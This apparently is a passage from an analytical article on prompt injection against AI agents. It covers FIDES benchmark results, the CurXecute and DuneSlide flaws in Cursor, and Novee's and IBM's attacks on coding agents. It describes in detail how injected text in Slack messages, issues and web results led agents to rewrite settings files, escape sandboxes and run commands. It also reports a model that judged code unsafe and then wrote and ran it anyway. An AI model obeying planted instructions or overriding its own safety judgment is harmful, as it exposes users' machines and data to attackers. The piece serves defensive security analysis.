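Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. An agent without defences allowed 152 successful injections, while FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected these and judged that none was a real breach. They had labelled every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted. This gave a clear test of the rules, but a company would not know in advance where attacks would appear.

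The protection substantially reduced how many tasks the agent could complete, even when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally over the four settings, the completion rate fell from about 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. FIDES did complete 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of checks, which is the comparison Costa and colleagues emphasise. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss, raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

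Some of the failures were deliberate. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much like the employee's assistant who is told to do whatever an email requests. FIDES blocked the resulting payments because untrusted text had influenced them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses two established kinds of exception that would let such work continue. Endorsement treats chosen untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, such as paying one particular bill. Declassification allows chosen confidential data, such as a delivery date, to be released. Deciding when these exceptions are safe is a longstanding problem, so labels do not remove the difficulty in Ravia's idea of consent.

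The security results also need updating. *APPA* (2026), which proposes a rival system, left AgentDojo out of its tests because leading models now resist the benchmark's standard injections without added defences. That does not show that they resist new attacks, and ReLeak's requests still worked on Copilot in 2026. In one test condition on a newer benchmark, AgentThreatBench, *APPA* found that 5.0% to 30.8% of attacks succeeded against two versions of FIDES. It limits this finding to the policies it tested, since such a system can block only what its policies prohibit.

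FIDES would not necessarily have stopped EchoLeak either. Costa and colleagues checked policies before tool calls and treated answers shown to the user as harmless. They noted, however, that a designer could check answers too. Microsoft's later article suggests treating links to servers outside an approved list as public channels, but the image in EchoLeak's answer went through Teams, which was on the list.

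Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support for similar checks. Developers using the Agent Framework have to label their own data sources. The system treats the contents of any unlabelled source as trusted and public, so a stranger's email from such a source would pass as trusted text.

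## The Cursor flaws and the claim that AI agents are insecure by design

EchoLeak exposed an employee's data, but it gave the attacker no way to run programs on her computer. Coding agents make that possible. In Cursor, a programmer describes a change and an agent carries it out by opening and editing files and running commands with the programmer's permissions. An injection can therefore lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Ravia's team published two reports of such flaws in Cursor, eleven months apart.

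### CurXecute

Ofir Abu, a researcher on the team, described the first flaw on 1 August 2025 in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* and called it CurXecute. Cursor connects to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and lists the connections in a settings file. An entry in this file can contain a command that starts the program handling the connection, so anyone who can add an entry can choose a command for the computer to run.

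This was dangerous because Cursor saved the agent's suggested edits to the file before the programmer had accepted them, and started any new entry immediately, without asking for confirmation. The command had therefore already run by the time the programmer could reject the edit.

In Abu's demonstration, a programmer had connected Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack, and an attacker posted a message in a public channel. When the programmer asked for a summary of her messages, the agent read the attacker's text, which led it to "improve" the settings file. The command it added only created an empty file, but a real attacker could have used one that stole data or installed ransomware. Abu warned that attackers could use issue trackers, customer-support inboxes and search engines in the same way, because they also pass strangers' text to the agent.

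Aim reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54135, on 7 July 2025. Cursor merged a patch the next day and released it in version 1.3. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* and Abu both give that version and a severity score of 8.6.

Cursor and Aim described the fault differently. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor blamed the missing approval step and said an attacker would have to combine it with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". Abu treated the injection as the root of the problem. SecurityWeek also reported that another company, BackSlash, had found four ways around Cursor's denylist of commands. That month, Ravia criticised model-file scanners for relying on the same kind of list.

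### DuneSlide

By default, Cursor 2 ran terminal commands automatically in a sandbox instead of asking the programmer to approve each one. Ravia (2026) explained in *DuneSlide* that this design was meant to prevent approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them, while keeping an injected command from harming the rest of the machine. His report, dated 1 July 2026, described two independent errors in how Cursor decided which files a sandboxed command could change.

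The first error involved the working directory, the folder in which a command runs. The sandbox let a command write to this folder, which was normally the programmer's project. However, the model could specify a different folder when it requested a command, and Cursor allowed writes to that folder without checking that it belonged to the project. An injection that influenced the model's request could therefore give a command write access outside the project.

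The other error involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Before writing through a link, Cursor tried to find out where the link led. If this failed, Cursor used the location of the link itself, which was inside the project, and allowed the write. Engineers call this "failing open", because the action is permitted when the check cannot be completed, whereas a safer check would have blocked the write.

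Either error let an attacker overwrite files outside the project, including the program that enforced the sandbox. Later commands from the same injection could then run without restrictions. Ravia called the attacks zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak, because the victim only had to make an ordinary request that led the agent to read a poisoned web result or text from a connected service. The flaws, CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549, each have a severity score of 9.8.

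Ravia's team reported the flaws to Cursor on 19 February 2026. Cursor at first declined to treat them as vulnerabilities and rejected the report four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor said its threat model, the set of attacks it designs against, did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even standard ones such as the official connection to Linear, a project-tracking service.

That position is reasonable if the server is malicious, because connecting to it is much like installing a hostile program. It is weaker for Linear, a legitimate service where the danger comes from text that someone typed into it. Having a programmer check every ticket before her agent reads it would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Cursor's reason also did not cover web search results, which could deliver the attack without an MCP server. If the sandbox exists to contain injected commands, an escape from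 it matters regardless of where those commands came from.

The team raised the matter with Cursor's security staff on 26 February, and the staff reopened it. Cursor fixed both errors in version 3.0, which SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws Could Lead to OS-Level Remote Code Execution* dates to 2 April, six weeks after the original report. Cursor did not confirm the second fix to the team until 1 June, and the CVE numbers followed on 5 June. Ravia wrote that these numbers confirmed the flaws' critical severity, but that rating comes from their scores of 9.8.

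### The general claim

Outside text influences a model's output, and that output determines what an agent does, so anyone who can get text into the model's context may be able to influence the agent's actions. A patch to one tool or settings file does not change this. Abu therefore called the pattern in CurXecute "intrinsic" and expected it to keep reappearing on other platforms.

Ravia's published wording is more limited than a claim about all AI agents. In *DuneSlide* he wrote of the "distinct architectural dangers" of letting language models run commands on their own. He said he might have blamed specific vulnerabilities if the Cursor flaws had been isolated, but his team was reporting flaws in "all popular coding agents". He concluded that protection needed to be "more systemic". He did not name the other products or describe their flaws, so readers could not yet check this part of his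 argument.

The argument establishes that outsiders can have some influence, but not how much harm they can do. An injection might spoil a summary or take over a computer, depending on the agent's tools and permissions. The argument applies less well to designs such as CaMeL, which fix the plan before reading any untrusted text. Such designs are awkward for coding agents, which often have to read files and error messages before deciding what to do next.

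### What other teams found

Other researchers were reporting similar problems when Abu published. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger released one report a day on injection flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) says that by mid-month the reports covered Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, among others. At the Black Hat conference that month, Lynch and Harang (2025) warned in *From Prompts to Pwns* that attackers could potentially control the model driving an agent, and advised care over which tools the agent could use. Both were on the AI security team at the chip company NVIDIA, as was Kai Greshake, who was listed first on the 2023 study of indirect prompt injection.

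The security writer Bruce Schneier was blunter: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*). He was discussing an attack that found access keys in a Google Drive account and sent them out in an image's web address, a method similar to EchoLeak's.

The most relevant evidence from 2026 came from the security company Novee, which presented attacks on three coding agents at Black Hat in August. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reported that each attack could begin with a single GitHub issue (a bug report or request posted to a software project). Novee tested the agents in their developers' own projects, with the default settings.

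| Agent | What Novee demonstrated | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Remote code execution and theft of access credentials | Several patches and a CVE number, CVE-2026-54316 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | A way around command restrictions, leading to credential theft and possible tampering with software that others use | A severity rating of 10.0 and a change to which inputs the agent trusts when it runs unattended |
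| OpenAI's Codex | Injected instructions that persisted in a file and affected later stages of the work | Separate stages in OpenAI's own project and a warning that the file is untrusted |

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, attacked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that were checking unfamiliar code for security problems. Instructions hidden in the code caused the agents to run malicious commands. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that developers cannot fix this at the level of the model, because models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. They advise against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. Their advice goes much further than Ravia's call for systemic protection and would rule out many ordinary uses of coding agents, since programmers constantly build on code written by strangers.

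The problem extends beyond coding. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* described attacks by the security company Zenity on five browsers with built-in agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four teams that had broken AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. A month earlier, OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

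These findings make Ravia's statement about other coding agents credible, but they are less useful for identifying the cause. Similar flaws in competing products could come from a weakness that all language models share, or from companies taking the same shortcuts in the software around them. Novee favoured the second explanation and blamed hidden assumptions about what that software could trust. Reports of successful attacks also give little indication of how often attempts fail.

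### Ordinary bugs that injections can reach

The Cursor flaws were conventional programming errors. Cursor ran a command before getting approval, accepted a folder name without checking it, and allowed a write when it could not resolve a link's destination. Its developers could fix all of these without changing the language model.

IBM Research found a similar pattern in two 2025 penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to reveal a system's weaknesses) on proprietary agent products. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues concluded in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) that many weaknesses in agents are of types long known in older computing systems.

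The first product was an assistant that read GitHub issues and proposed repairs. An attacker could add hidden instructions to an issue, which GitHub did not show to readers but the assistant still processed. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands had lesser-known features that could start other programs. The testers used these features to take control of the assistant's environment and found that it had access to stored copies of other projects' code. The company's monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

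Before the test, the assistant's developers had relied partly on user approval. They told IBM that anyone who tagged an issue for the assistant was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". If consent were that broad, almost nothing the assistant did would count as an LLM scope violation under Ravia's definition, which requires that the user has not explicitly consented. But a user cannot meaningfully approve instructions she cannot see, such as those in the hidden text.

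The second product let customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. They could also use a debugging page to run code without involving the model, so that flaw did not depend on prompt injection and a perfectly reliable model would not have prevented it.

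Eykholt and colleagues did use the word "intrinsic" about another system, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can control much of a user's computer. In the February 2026 code they examined, OpenClaw's main session ran outside a sandbox by default and could change OpenClaw's own code, so an injection could in theory turn off its protections. They attributed this danger to the agent's power to act as the user. DuneSlide was a similar case in practice, because Cursor's agent could overwrite the program that confined it. But a developer can restrict an agent's permissions, unlike a model's basic handling of text, although the agent then becomes less useful.

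Ravia's best argument in *DuneSlide* is that injections turn bugs that used to be nearly harmless into serious ones. In most conventional software, a remote attacker cannot choose a command's working directory or create links on the victim's machine, so programmers have had little reason to defend the code that handles these operations against outsiders. An injection gives outsiders access to that code through the agent.

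This supports a moderate version of the claim that AI agents are insecure by design. Each patch blocks a real way to cause harm, and a well-built sandbox can block many at once. But the agent may still follow a stranger's instructions, and an attacker who controls it this way can look for another bug. The ReLeak attacks that Simonovich described in December 2026 followed this pattern in Copilot. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, but hostile emails could still influence the model.

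### How often injections succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a large public competition that offers one measure of how well agents resist injection. Expert attackers spent a month trying to break the rules set for agents that used 22 leading models of the time. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty.

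An attacker who can keep trying has much better odds. If each attempt had an independent one-in-thirty chance, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (29/30)ⁿ

This gives about 49% for 20 attempts and 97% for 100. These figures only illustrate the effect of persistence, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, and some agents are harder to fool than others. The figures help explain why a filter that stops most injections may not protect a company for long.

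Zou and colleagues also built a test set from the competition's data, and its attacks succeeded against the tested agents nearly 100% of the time. None of the agents was immune, but the success rate overstates the risk from a typical injection because the test set was deliberately difficult.

The competition took place in 2025, so its figures do not describe current models, which have become better at resisting familiar injections such as those in AgentDojo. The figures also count many kinds of rule violations, and do not measure how likely an injection is to lead to remote code execution.

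### Cato's interest and its public challenge

Ravia's employer benefits if customers believe that patches are not enough. In his article on CurXecute, Abu called the weakness intrinsic and then immediately said that runtime guardrails "remain essential even after patches" and that Aim supplied them. Cato Networks now sells its AI security products worldwide. Abu's recommendation does not follow from his argument, because hostile text may also mislead a guardrail built on a language model. Eykholt and colleagues recommend input and output filters, but also strict sandboxes, narrower permissions and better logging.

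On 17 November 2026 Cato opened a public test of its newest product, AgentSense. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильская компания предлагает 30 тысяч долларов тем, кто сумеет обмануть ИИ* (2026) reported that the company would divide $30,000 among the first three people to divert a protected agent from its task. Contestants had to plant instructions in material the agent would process. Cato says AgentSense checks whether an agent's decisions and results match what the user originally wanted, and analyses how untrusted content affects the agent's behaviour. In principle, this could catch attacks with previously unseen wording, if the product infers the user's intention correctly.

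Six days later, *This security company is offering $10,000* (Cawley, 2026) still described the prizes as available. A successful entry would prove that attackers can get past AgentSense at least sometimes. A lack of winners would be harder to interpret without knowing how many people tried and how skilled they were. AgentSense might also stop every contestant but be impractical because it blocks the agent's legitimate work, which the contest did not measure.
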